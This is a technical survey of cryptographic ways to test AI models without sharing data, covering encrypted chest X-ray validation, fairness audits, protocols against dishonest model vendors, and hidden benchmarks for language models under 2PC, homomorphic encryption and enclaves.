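The first large test on medical images came from researchers at Stanford University, Microsoft Research and CARING, an Indian research centre for medical imaging. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021) describe two ways hospitals usually try out a commercial model. The vendor can install a locked-down copy on the hospital's own computers, with encrypted weight files and blocked network ports. Alternatively, the hospital can send anonymised patient data to the vendor after both sides sign agreements and an ethics board approves.

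The study used CrypTFlow2 to avoid both. The model was a DenseNet-121 with 7 million parameters that reads a chest X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels and gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The researchers took the model from a public competition based on Stanford's CheXpert collection of X-rays.

They tested it on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. Of these, 668 came from the CheXpert test set, which covers 500 patients. Eight radiologists had labelled the set, and the majority vote of five of them served as the correct answer. The other 481 images, the CARING500 test set, came from three hospitals and three outpatient centres, and three radiologists agreed on their labels.

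One rented computer ran the vendor's side and another ran the hospital's, each with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A single 0.3 MB X-ray took 15 minutes and 60 GB of traffic. Without encryption, the model took 0.3 seconds.

The study measured performance by AUC, which medical papers often call AUROC. This table gives the results for the diseases that both test sets covered, and the average over all the findings tested on each set:

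| Finding | CheXpert, ordinary | CheXpert, encrypted | CARING500, ordinary | CARING500, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Consolidation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average of all findings tested | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Soin and colleagues also compared the distributions of the model's outputs with and without encryption and found no significant shift. The lowest p-value was 0.11, for the heart finding on CheXpert. They concluded that the outputs were equivalent, but such a test can't establish that because it may miss a small shift. They had both outputs for every image, so counting how often the two disagreed would have been a stronger check. Still, the CARING500 results leave little doubt, because the AUCs were the same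 to two decimal places for all four findings.

Processing the 1,149 images one after another, at 15 minutes each, would take 12 days. Soin and colleagues point out that a hospital can rent many computers and process all the images at once, which would in principle take 15 minutes. They also argue that the comparison with 0.3 seconds is misleading, because an ordinary test can begin only after weeks or months of legal work. They did not compare the costs of the two approaches or try CT or MRI scans, which they expected to take longer.

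The network connection may be a bigger obstacle than the computing time. The two rented computers could exchange 3 gigabits per second, so sending the 60 GB for one image took less than three of the 15 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the same transfer would take 80 minutes, and renting more computers would not help if they all shared that line. In practice the hospital would have to do what the researchers did and put its unencrypted scans on a rented computer in a data centre, whose operator it would have to trust.

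Microsoft's *EzPC*, an article named after the software framework that includes CrypTFlow2, presents the CARING half of the study as a separate validation. It rounds the number of images up to 500 and reports that the run took five days and cost less than $100. (At 15 minutes per image, 481 images take about five days.) Microsoft calls it the first secure validation of a production-grade AI model. The researchers had also run the model on the same images without encryption for comparison, so this was a trial of the technique rather than a real purchase in which the buyer and seller had to hide their data from each other.

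### Who learned what

Soin and colleagues treated a secure test as a series of separate predictions. For each image, the hospital's side learned the model's output, and the vendor's side learned nothing. Afterwards, the hospital's side compared the outputs with the true labels and calculated the AUC itself, so the labels never entered the joint computation.

The study therefore has the same two weaknesses as the 2020 purchase protocol. The hospital's side would obtain about 16,000 numbers (14 probabilities for each of 1,149 images) that it could use to imitate the model, and the vendor would have to trust the result the hospital's side reported.

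A diagram in Microsoft's article illustrates a stricter kind of test, whose output would be a single yes or no on whether the model's accuracy on the test set exceeds 70%. The X-ray study stopped one step earlier, at the individual predictions.

The missing step would have added almost no traffic. Comparing labels for a ten-class model takes about 32 kB per scan, less than a millionth of the 60 GB for the prediction. An AUC takes more work because it depends on how patients rank against each other. The 2PC would have to compare every pair of scans, since comparing only ill patients with healthy ones would show the vendor who was ill. For 500 scans, this means about 125,000 comparisons for each disease. At CrypTFlow2's rate for 32-bit numbers, they would take about 60 MB, a thousandth of the traffic for one X-ray, plus a little more to bring in the hidden labels.

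### PrivFair: revealing only the score

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) did include the last step. It is a software library for checking whether a company's model treats groups of people equally. The company keeps its weights secret, and an outside investigator keeps the test data secret, including each person's gender or other sensitive attribute.

One of its protocols measures accuracy separately for two groups. It predicts a label for every item and keeps the predictions in shares. It then subtracts each predicted label from the true one and checks whether the difference is zero, which gives a hidden 1 for a correct prediction and a hidden 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying this bit by another hidden bit, which is 1 for members of the first group, leaves a 1 only for correct predictions in that group. The protocol adds these up and divides by the group's hidden size. The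 investigator learns each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, but none of the individual predictions. The company learns none of the results.

Other protocols in the library compare groups by how often the model gives them a positive answer or correctly recognises their positive cases.

The company and the investigator can run the computation between themselves or hand it to three servers, of which at most one may be corrupt. Either version can protect against semi-honest or malicious parties. Pentyala and colleagues measured all four combinations with a network of 1.48 million parameters that recognises seven emotions in pictures of faces. They used 56 images and expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of images, which gives the last column:

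| Setting | 56 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, semi-honest | 1.6 hours | 29 hours |
| Two parties, malicious | 11.9 hours | 8.8 days |
| Three servers, semi-honest | 30 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Three servers, malicious | 3.3 minutes | 1 hour |

Nearly all of this time went into the predictions. In the slowest setting, one fairness test took 42,745 seconds, of which only 229 came after the model had labelled the images. Small models are much quicker. For a credit-scoring formula with 47 parameters and 200 applicants, two semi-honest parties needed about three seconds, and two malicious ones about four minutes.

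Three servers are about 200 times faster than two parties on the image network, but Soin and colleagues argue against a third party because of the risk of collusion and because bringing in another organisation may create the legal work that the hospital hoped to avoid. They make this criticism of several earlier systems, including PriMIA, which Kaissis and colleagues (2021) used in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* to classify children's chest X-rays under encryption.

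Pentyala and colleagues prefer the strictest setting where the data are sensitive, since it is acceptable for an audit to take hours or days. But their three-server version is faster, and its servers can also store shares of many companies' models, so an investigator can later pick one to test without the company being online. For a regulator that tests dozens of models a year, this could make it worth finding three independent operators.

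### Since 2022

Researchers have continued to make the alternating method faster. Jeong and colleagues ran Cheetah on ResNet-50 over a local network. Each photograph took 121 seconds, 97 of which went into the convolutions, the weighted sums of an image network. Their own system, Jaguar, replaces the usual prime modulus in the ciphertexts with a power of two. The vendor can then reduce a number modulo that power by dropping its upper bits, and can cut off surplus decimal places before the ReLU instead of afterwards, without exchanging any messages. Across three networks, Jaguar was 2.1 to 3.7 times faster than Cheetah. At Cheetah's rate, 1,000 photographs processed one after another would take 34 hours, and the largest of these speed-ups would reduce that to about nine.

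By comparison, the much shallower ResNet-18 took four minutes per photograph under HE alone, even with a graphics card. *CryptoGen* (2026) applies the alternating method beyond image classifiers, to models that generate text.

Some medical imaging researchers still favor HE alone, despite the extra computation. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025) reduce that computation in *Privacy Preserving Chest X-ray Classification in Latent Space* by classifying compressed versions of the X-rays.

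There is little public evidence that hospitals have adopted any of these methods to choose products. Microsoft counted more than 200 companies selling AI to healthcare providers, and said that the agreements needed for a test often take several months, so demand seems real. But a locked-down copy of the model on the hospital's computers runs at full speed and doesn't require cryptographers. A vendor satisfied with that protection has little reason to use a method that takes 15 minutes and 60 GB for every X-ray.

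## 2020 to 2026: model owners who cheat

The systems that made private tests of deep networks practical, such as CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah, assume that the vendor follows the protocol. But a vendor earns money if its model scores well, so it has a motive to cheat. It could do so in three ways.

A dishonest vendor could falsify the computation. In the mask-and-compare protocol, the vendor prepares the garbled circuit that counts the correct predictions, and the hospital evaluates the circuit without seeing what its gates do. The vendor could therefore prepare one that outputs 1,000 out of 1,000 for any model. It could also try to read the hospital's scans. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a malicious vendor can exploit semi-honest protocols to read the other side's data while still returning correct predictions, so the hospital would notice nothing.

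A vendor that sells predictions over the internet might use its best model for the test and a cheaper one for the hospital's patients. Even two-party computation that is secure against malicious parties allows this, because each party can choose its own input.

A vendor that has seen the scans and diagnoses can also build a model that does well on them and badly on everything else, as the 2018 lemma showed. The hospital would then get a correctly computed score that is little evidence of how well the model would do on future patients.

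General-purpose protection against malicious parties is slow. In the PrivFair audits, it raised the time for 56 face images from 1.6 to 11.9 hours. Most of the methods below reduce the added time by assuming that only the model owner cheats and that the verifier follows the protocol.

### 2021: a signed hash of the tested model

Segal and colleagues bring in a regulator that tests a model once and vouches for it afterwards. They designed the method to check whether a model makes equally many errors for different groups of people, but a regulator could test accuracy in the same way:

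1. The regulator publishes a key with which anyone can check its digital signatures.
2. The model owner and the regulator start a secure computation. The owner enters its model, and the regulator enters hidden test items with their true labels.
3. The computation predicts the labels, compares them with the true ones and tells the regulator whether the model passed. It also gives the regulator a hash of the model.
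4. If the model passed, the regulator signs the hash together with a description of the test, and sends the signature to the owner.
5. Whenever a client uses the model, the client and the owner run another secure computation. The client receives the prediction and a hash of the model that the owner entered this time. It accepts the prediction only if the regulator has signed that hash.

To use a different model in step 5, the owner would have to forge a signature or find two models with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do either. The regulator and the client learn the hash, but they can't work out the weights from it.

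The hash is easy to compute on an ordinary computer but takes a lot of work inside a secure computation. Segal and colleagues estimate that SHA-3, a standard hash function, takes 24 AND gates per bit of input. A large model has to be hashed in blocks, and the blocks' hashes are combined in pairs until one is left. This doubles the figure to 48. Running the model takes at least 191 AND gates per bit of its weights, so the hash adds about 25%.

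That estimate applies if the whole model runs as a Boolean circuit. Specialised systems run models much more efficiently, and Segal and colleagues acknowledge that the hash then adds relatively more overhead. The chest X-ray network of 2021 had 7 million weights. At 32 bits each, hashing them would take about 10.8 billion AND gates and, in a garbled circuit, 344 GB of traffic. That is nearly six times the 60 GB that CrypTFlow2 needed to classify an X-ray. The test requires only one hash for all the scans, but a client of an online service would need a new one each time it used the model.

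A hospital that buys the model outright can avoid the repeated cost. It can hash the delivered copy on its own computer and compare the result with the signed hash. It can also repeat its test on the copy, as in the 2020 purchase protocol. The signature then serves mainly as evidence in a dispute.

Good test data may be harder to find than computing power. Segal and colleagues calculate that a regulator comparing 100 groups needs about 6,800 test items per group to confirm that error rates differ by less than 10 percentage points, if the measured difference is 5 points. They also trained models on six datasets. For three of these, no model passed even when a difference of 10 points was allowed, because the test sets were too small or the differences too large.

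They also looked for a way to use data the owner already knows. The regulator alters each known item at random, for instance by changing an image without changing its label, and tests the model on the altered versions. In experiments with face images from UTKFace, error rates differed by 2.7 points in a model trained normally and by 13.9 points in one trained on biased data. But the guarantee holds only if fair and unfair models respond differently to the alterations, and a regulator can't verify this for every model an owner might build.

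### 2022: proofs for a split network

HE hides the scans from the vendor, but it gives the hospital no evidence of what the vendor computed. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) adds zero-knowledge proofs. It is designed for an online marketplace where developers advertise models, several testers contribute data, and buyers later want to rely on the test results without having taken part.

The developer splits its network in two. It keeps the first layers secret and hands the rest to a service provider with powerful computers. The test then runs as follows:

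1. The testers commit to their test data and upload encrypted images.
2. The developer publishes commitments to both parts of the network, and only then downloads the encrypted images.
3. It runs the secret part on the encrypted images and proves that it did so correctly.
4. The service provider receives the results in a form it can decrypt, runs the public part on them without encryption, and compares the predicted labels with the true ones.
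5. It publishes the accuracy and proves that it used the right inputs and the public part to which the developer had committed.

The computers that run the marketplace combine the proofs and check them. A later buyer only has to look up the outcome.

Weng and colleagues split the network because encrypted computation is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation, and proving that an encrypted computation is correct adds even more work. Splitting weakens privacy, because the service provider sees the values that pass from the secret part to the public part and might be able to reconstruct the images from them. The developer has to choose the splitting point carefully or train the network so that these values reveal less.

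Weng and colleagues leave the true labels unencrypted because they assume that labels can be public. That may be acceptable for photographs of animals or road signs, but a hospital's labels are its patients' diagnoses. Revealing them would also tell the vendor how common each disease is in the test set. The vendor could no longer change the model it had committed to, but it could use this knowledge to prepare the next one.

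Running most of a small digit-recognition network under encryption took 12,687 seconds for 100 images, so 1,000 images would take about 35 hours. Keeping only the first convolution secret would cut the time by about three quarters. The proofs are also slow. Weng and colleagues made generating them up to 13.9 times faster for large matrix multiplications, but checking the proof for a single convolution layer on 1,000 unencrypted digit images still took more than 15 hours. A marketplace could justify this much computation if many buyers relied on the result, but it would be a lot for one hospital.

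### 2022: a 2PC that withstands a malicious owner

*VerifyML* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) instead strengthens the 2PC itself. Like DELPHI, it uses HE for the weighted sums and garbled circuits for ReLU. It also attaches authentication tags to the shared numbers so that the client can detect whether the model owner has altered them.

VerifyML is another fairness test. The client receives a prediction for every test item and calculates the error rates itself, so it could also calculate the accuracy. Its true labels never enter the computation. As in the chest X-ray study, however, the client sees every individual output, and both sides know the network's architecture.

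With VerifyML, the two sides can do more than 95% of the work before the client enters its data. The remaining steps ran 32.6 times faster than in existing methods on the digit classifier LeNet and 32.2 times faster on ResNet-18. A hospital testing 1,000 scans would also have to count the preparation time, where the speedup is smaller. VerifyML prepares the multiplication triples for the weighted sums up to 1.7 times faster than earlier methods, with less than a tenth of the traffic.

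This protects the hospital against a falsified computation. The vendor could still pass the test with one model and later serve patients with another.

### 2023: known answers among real queries

Fusion, by Dong and colleagues, stops a vendor from switching models after the test by running the test and the real work at the same time. The hospital makes several copies of each patient's scan, adds scans whose diagnoses it already knows, and shuffles them all. The vendor then classifies them under a semi-honest protocol such as Cheetah. The hospital checks whether the model is accurate enough on the known scans and whether all copies of each patient's scan received the same label. If either check fails, it rejects the whole batch.

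Suppose the hospital has scans from two patients, Ann and Ben. It makes two copies of each and adds two scans with known diagnoses, making six in total. To give a wrong answer for one patient without being caught, a vendor must falsify both copies of that patient's scan and answer the other four correctly. It can't tell the six scans apart, so it has to guess which two to falsify. Only two of the 15 possible pairs are copies of the same patient's scan, so the chance of cheating undetected is 2/15, or about 13%. The chance of falsifying both patients' results undetected is 1/15, because only one of the 15 possible sets of four scans contains all four copies.

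In general, if the hospital has R patients' scans, makes B copies of each and adds T known scans, a vendor that tries to falsify i patients' results succeeds with probability

C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three copies of each scan and three known scans, the chance of falsifying one result in the example falls from 2/15 to 2/84, or 2.4%. With 512 patients, five copies and 100 known scans, it is less than one in a trillion. For simplicity, the formula counts any wrong answer on a known scan as detection. In practice the hospital has to tolerate a few, because honest models make mistakes too.

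The copies expose a vendor that tampers with individual results, but not one that uses the same poor model throughout, since that model gives every copy the same wrong label. Only the known scans can reveal such a model. In experiments on six datasets, the accuracy on 100 known items was usually within about 2 points of the accuracy on a large test set, but Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only a margin of 13.6 points at 95% confidence. A hospital with 512 patients that wanted a guaranteed 2-point margin could add 4,600 known scans instead of 100, which would raise the total predictions from 2,660 to 7,160.

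Dong and colleagues take their known items from public datasets. The vendor may have trained its model on the same data, so the hospital would do better to use its own unpublished labelled scans.

Fusion costs little compared with general protection against malicious parties. Dong and colleagues tested it against LevioSA, an earlier protocol with such protection, on 1,845 speech samples and a four-layer network:

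| | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LevioSA | 34.6 minutes | 20.7 GiB |
| Fusion | 0.72 minutes | 0.67 GiB |

Fusion was 48.06 times faster than LevioSA and used 30.90 times less communication, even though it classified every sample five times. LevioSA also doesn't check whether the model is accurate.

On the photograph classifier ResNet50, Fusion needed 8.678 minutes and 10.117 GiB of traffic per photograph over a long-distance connection, including the copies and known samples. CrypTFlow2, which has no protection against cheating, needed 10.2 minutes and 26.7 GiB. Fusion did better mainly because it ran on the newer Cheetah. On a local network, where traffic matters less, CrypTFlow2 was faster, taking 4.0 minutes to Fusion's 5.2. The Fusion figures are for batches of 512 photographs. With a batch of eight, the hospital needs eight copies of each photograph to be equally safe, and the time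 rises to 34 minutes per photograph.

Chen and colleagues point out that Fusion's checks don't stop a malicious vendor from secretly reading the scans through the semi-honest protocol. This would also undermine the correctness check, because a vendor that can read the scans can tell which ones are copies. Fusion is therefore safest with an underlying protocol that keeps the scans secret even from a malicious vendor, but that protocol would be less efficient.

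### 2025: proving accuracy, then using the same model

In Chen and colleagues' system, Conan, the vendor first commits to its model, then proves in zero knowledge that this model reaches the required accuracy on a test set chosen by the client. The two sides then use the same committed model to classify the client's private data, through a two-party computation that is secure against a malicious vendor.

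The commitment consists of a tag for every weight. Suppose the two sides calculate modulo 101 and the vendor has the weight x = 20. The hospital picks two secret numbers, Δ = 7 and K = 33. Through a protocol that hides the weight from the hospital and the secret numbers from the vendor, the vendor obtains the tag

M = K + Δ·x = 33 + 140 = 173, which reduces to 72

If the vendor later wants to replace the 20 with a 21, it needs the tag 79, which is 7 more than 72. But it doesn't know that Δ is 7, so it has to guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Conan uses a 44-bit prime number instead of 101, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 17 trillion.

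The hospital uses the same Δ for all the weights and a new K for each. Tags can then be added just like the numbers they protect, so the two sides can check a sum without extra work. Multiplication is harder. If the hospital holds the shares h₁ and h₂ of two numbers and the vendor holds v₁ and v₂, the product is

(h₁ + v₁)·(h₂ + v₂) = h₁h₂ + v₁v₂ + h₁v₂ + v₁h₂

The hospital computes h₁h₂ alone, while the vendor computes v₁v₂ alone and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. They compute the mixed terms together, using HE and the tags. They can check many multiplications at once, so the protection adds relatively little work.

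For ReLU, Conan uses garbled circuits that the client prepares and the model owner evaluates. The model owner therefore can't prepare a false circuit, and it can't falsify the output either, because it obtains only the keys for the correct result. In the mask-and-compare protocol, the hospital could likewise prepare the counting circuit. The oblivious transfers would then have to be secure against a malicious receiver, and the vendor would have to trust the hospital to prepare the right circuit.

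To produce the accuracy proof, the vendor has to see the test scans, which is a drawback for a hospital that wants to keep them confidential. The vendor has already committed to its model, so it can't adapt that model to the scans, but the hospital can't reuse them to test the vendor's next model.

Chen and colleagues tested Conan on a two-layer network for MNIST digits and a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs. Committing to the model and proving the result for one test image took less than 75 seconds in every case. They did not report the time for a whole test set. Over a long-distance connection, classifying one private input took 11.44 seconds for a digit and 75.71 seconds for a photograph.

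On a local network, Conan made these private predictions faster than Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that protects each side against the other. Conan was 16.54 times faster for digits and 67.36 times faster for photographs, although it used one processor thread and Overdrive used eight. Part of the speedup comes from Conan's weaker guarantee, which assumes that the client follows the protocol.

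A hospital could keep its test scans secret by leaving out the accuracy proof and submitting the scans to the model as private inputs. At the long-distance rates, classifying 1,000 digits would take 3.2 hours, and 1,000 small photographs would take 21 hours. That is acceptable for a single test, but these networks are tiny compared with the one for chest X-rays. Chen and colleagues say that Conan also works with transformers in principle, although their complicated non-linear functions would make it much slower.

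### 2026: when both sides may cheat

*SecDVA* scores a seller's dataset on the buyer's model and hidden benchmark. It protects against sellers who select or duplicate examples to make their data look more valuable, and against buyers who try to make the computation reveal more of the data than it should.

The designers make this practical by adding a dealer, a third party that hands out random numbers before the computation starts. The dealer never receives the model, the benchmark or the dataset, and it learns nothing about them unless it colludes with one side. A data-trading platform or a large cloud company could take this role. A dealer requires less trust than a server that takes part in the whole computation, but the two sides still have to agree on one.

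Training a large model inside a secure computation would take too long. *SecDVA* instead uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of training. For large models, the buyer therefore gets an estimate of how useful the data would be, rather than the exact accuracy before and after training. Assessing one batch of data for a large transformer took about two hours.

*SecDVA* also introduces a faster way to check that the seller enters the dataset it committed to. An earlier system recomputed a hash inside the secure computation, which took 529 seconds for 2²⁰ bits, or 128 KiB. At that rate, checking the 7 million weights of the chest X-ray network would take about 31 hours. *SecDVA* uses a different kind of commitment, which the two sides can convert directly into shares with tags, and reports an improvement of three orders of magnitude. The technique does not require the committed numbers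 to be a dataset, so a vendor should be able to commit to its weights in the same way. That would remove much of the overhead of the signed hashes proposed in 2021.

### Commit first, then test on unseen data

The methods differ in whom they guard against, how they tie the test to later use, and how much of the test data the owner sees:

| Method | Who may cheat | What ties the test to later use | What the owner sees of the test data |
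|---|---|---|---|
| Segal and colleagues | Model owner | A signed hash, checked at each use | Nothing |
| Weng and colleagues | Developer and service provider | Published commitments to both parts of the network | True labels; images only encrypted |
| Xu and colleagues | Model owner | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dong and colleagues | Model owner | Known items in the same batch as real queries | Known items come from public data |
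| Chen and colleagues | Model owner | Tags on the committed weights | All of it, but only after committing |
| *SecDVA* | Buyer and seller | A commitment to the dataset | Nothing (the owner is the seller of the dataset) |

A commitment doesn't make a test reliable if the vendor already knew the test data when it chose its model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that certificates based on test data known beforehand need not hold on fresh data. Hiding the test set is also not enough if the vendor can deliver a different model afterwards.

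The order of the steps therefore matters as much as the cryptography. The vendor should commit to its model before the hospital tests it on scans the vendor has not seen. If the vendor delivers the model, the hospital can check it against the commitment once. If the vendor keeps the model and sells predictions, the hospital needs a check for each new batch of scans.

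## 2024 to 2026: language models, private benchmarks and enclaves

Developers can accidentally train a language model on the questions used to test it, a problem researchers call contamination. They gather training text from across the web, where researchers also publish most benchmarks, the question sets used to compare models. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

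*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for questions to leak. Researchers who test a closed model through its public interface send their questions to the company that owns it, and the terms of use may allow the company to train on them. The paper cites a review that found that 42% of the publications it examined may have leaked test data this way to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The leaks came to about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. Translating a benchmark doesn't make it safe, because a model may have learned the answers from the English original.

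Contamination is hard to detect afterwards. One method tests whether a model picks the original wording of a benchmark question from among several paraphrases. This works only if the paraphrases are good, and in languages other than English they often aren't. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 language models, and a finding that contamination inflates the scores of larger models more. Benchmark makers therefore have the same reason to hide their questions as the hospital had to hide its scans.

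### Five ways to run a hidden benchmark

TRUCE is an open-source platform from Microsoft Research that supports five ways to test a model. The verifier can send its questions to the model owner and trust it not to train on them. If the model is public, the verifier can run it on its own computers. Both sides can also give the model and the questions to a trusted third party or an enclave, or they can run 2PC with EzPC, the software used in the chest X-ray study.

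Rajore and colleagues compared the last three on four models. They rented machines with one H100 graphics card each and, for EzPC, connected two of them at 24 gigabits per second. The table gives the time per item and EzPC's traffic for the whole test:

| Model and test set | Items | Trusted third party | Enclave | EzPC | EzPC traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, SST2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.32 s | 1,442 GB |
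| Airavata, IndicXNLI (Indian languages) | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.16 s | 75,711 GB |
| Llama2-7B, LAMBADA (missing words) | 5,153 | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.27 s | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16, ImageNet (photographs) | 10,000 | 0.0006 s | 0.0006 s | 0.33 s | 3,167 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the time for Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. EzPC took about 230 times as long as the trusted third party for this model, and roughly 600 to 1,500 times as long for the other three models.

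The LAMBADA test takes 17.6 hours with EzPC, at 12.27 seconds per item, compared with less than five minutes without protection. A buyer who runs the test once could accept that, but the traffic is a bigger obstacle. Each item requires 38.6 GB of traffic, and sending the data for the whole test over a 1 gigabit-per-second line would take up to 18 days.

The real transfer time is probably shorter. Even at 24 gigabits per second, sending 38.6 GB would take 12.9 seconds, which is longer than the whole prediction took, so the total probably counts data sent in both directions at once. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the protocol that EzPC used here, reports only 12 GB per input for the same model. At 12 GB per input, the transfer would take about six days.

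### The dealer behind EzPC's figures

Rajore and colleagues say that the two sides need not trust anyone when using EzPC, although its fastest versions assume that both are semi-honest. The TRUCE comparison does not mention that Sigma also needs random numbers from a trusted dealer, like the one in *SecDVA*.

Sigma uses the dealer for a technique called function secret sharing. Suppose the two sides calculate modulo 10, with 5 to 9 representing −5 to −1, and need the ReLU of a hidden value, −2. The dealer has picked an input mask of 5 and an output mask of 4, and prepared a table with one entry for each possible masked input. The entry at position 3, for example, is for the value 3 − 5 = −2, so it is ReLU(−2) + 4 = 4. The dealer splits every entry into two shares and gives each side one share of each.

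During the test, both sides see the masked value, −2 + 5 = 3. They look up position 3 and find, say, 9 and 5. The sum, 14, reduces to 4, which is the masked result and the next layer's input.

Real values have around 50 bits, so a full table would need 2⁵⁰ entries. Function secret sharing replaces each side's table with a short key, which that side uses to calculate the entry it needs. Sigma also simplifies the functions. Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth curve that differs from ReLU only near zero. Sigma computes ReLU and looks up the difference in a table of 256 entries.

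The dealer knows all the masks and could share them, which would let the vendor read the hospital's questions or the hospital read the weights. Each prediction also needs new keys, and the 23 seconds that Gupta and colleagues report for Llama2-7B do not include the time to make them.

Sigma's calculation is accurate. On LAMBADA, Llama2-7B got 70.17% of passages right with ordinary arithmetic and 69.92% with Sigma's, a difference of about 13 passages out of 5,153.

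### Checking questions that nobody may see

A hidden benchmark can be bad without anyone noticing, and the 2018 proposals did not settle how to make a buyer test fairly. Rajore and colleagues suggest a spot check, in which the verifier first publishes a commitment to each question and its answer. An auditor picks 100 of these commitments at random, the verifier opens them, and the auditor checks the quality of the revealed questions and answers. If fewer than 95% of the benchmark's items are good, the chance that all 100 pass is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

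The auditor sees 100 questions, which the verifier may not want to reveal. The verifier could also show the auditor a good benchmark and then use a different one in the test. To rule this out in a two-party computation, the verifier would have to prove in zero knowledge that it used the items it had committed to. This is simpler with an enclave, which can check the commitments itself.

### Language models under homomorphic encryption

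A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token that could come next. It is therefore a classifier with many classes, 128,256 for Llama 3.

Researchers can now run such models under HE alone. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) processed 128 encrypted tokens with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in 366 seconds on one H100. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds, and to 25.3 seconds on eight cards. Their final values differed from the correct ones by about 0.035%. Another system, Sylph, took 20 seconds on eight cards of a different type. DNAGPT, which is 80 times smaller than this version of Llama 3, took nearly two hours per input even with the data owner's help.

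Part of the improvement comes from controlling extreme values. The polynomials that replace a network's non-linear functions need a higher degree to cover a wider range, and language models produce a few values far larger than the rest. Fan and colleagues describe two remedies. The model owner can put a fixed, public piece of text before every question, which absorbs some of the extremes, and can apply a rotation to the values so that the remaining extremes spread over many positions. Neither remedy guarantees that the values for an unusual question will stay within the range.

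You et al. split each input across the eight cards to answer a single query quickly. A verifier with many questions would finish sooner by giving each card a separate question. Together, the cards would then finish a question every 11.8 seconds on average, so 1,000 questions would take 3.3 hours instead of seven.

These systems have mostly processed short inputs and predicted one token. Llama-3-8B can answer a multiple-choice question with one token by scoring each of the letters A to D. *Cerium* (2025) tested encrypted Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions because the token limit ruled out standard language-model benchmarks.

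The mask-and-compare protocol works well for such questions because the vendor has to return only the scores for the four answer letters. With 20-bit scores, the comparison takes about 210 AND gates per question, or less than 7 kB of garbled tables.

If any token could be the answer, the circuit would have to compare all 128,256 scores, which would take about 10 million AND gates and 316 MB. HE may then be the better choice. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.5 seconds of GPU time, averaged over a batch, to find the largest of these scores under encryption.

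The vendor should check what each system protects. In Fan and colleagues' design, the client uses part of the model, a table of about half a billion weights, to convert its tokens into lists of numbers, which it then encrypts. The design treats all the model's weights as public and protects only the client's text. A vendor with a secret model would have to add the masks and extra noise described earlier, and find a way to avoid giving the client the table.

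### Language models in a two-party computation

The 2PC systems are faster if someone else prepares the keys. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on Sigma with a tool that turns each non-linear function into the same two steps, a set of comparisons and a table lookup. It ran Llama-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds, while Sigma took 12.5 seconds on the same hardware.

The dealer needed another 6.6 seconds to make the keys, which took up 160 GB and worked for only one input. Sending them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take 21 minutes. Keys for 1,000 questions would fill 160 TB. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, so hiding the weights could take longer.

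The network connection between the two sides also affects the running time. BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, took 1.15 seconds in the experiment. Ma and colleagues estimate that it would take 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower, longer connection.

Without a dealer, the two sides have to do all the work themselves. Ma and colleagues tested BOLT, which combines HE with 2PC, on a BERT model with 128 tokens. It took five to six minutes and 58 GB of traffic. Some of the difference arose because BOLT ran without a graphics card.

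The table shows what 1,000 inputs would take at the reported rates:

| System | Method | Model and input | Graphics cards | Per input | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s | 4.2 days |
| You and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | 26 hours |
| You and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 8 H100, sharing each input | 25.3 s | 7 hours |
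| Rajore and colleagues | 2PC with dealer | Llama2-7B, LAMBADA | 2 H100 | 12.3 s | 3.4 hours |
| Ma and colleagues | 2PC with dealer | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 10.6 s | 3 hours |

At the end of 2026, a verifier can therefore test a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 short multiple-choice questions in a few hours to a day. The leading models are far larger. If running time under HE grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take more than three hours per question on one H100, even if it fitted into memory. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check hosted models, finds that most cryptographic tests use models no larger than BERT.

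### Answers in free text

In a multiple-choice test, the 2PC only has to check whether two letters are equal. Grading free-text answers takes more judgement. If the reference answer is "pneumonia in the left lower lobe", then "left basal pneumonia" is also correct, while "no pneumonia in the left lower lobe" is wrong even though it adds only one word to the reference.

Each of Llama 3's tokens fits into 17 bits, so an exact comparison of two 20-token answers takes only 339 AND gates and about 11 kB. But it would reject the first of these answers as well as the second. Exact comparison works for LAMBADA, where the answer is a single word.

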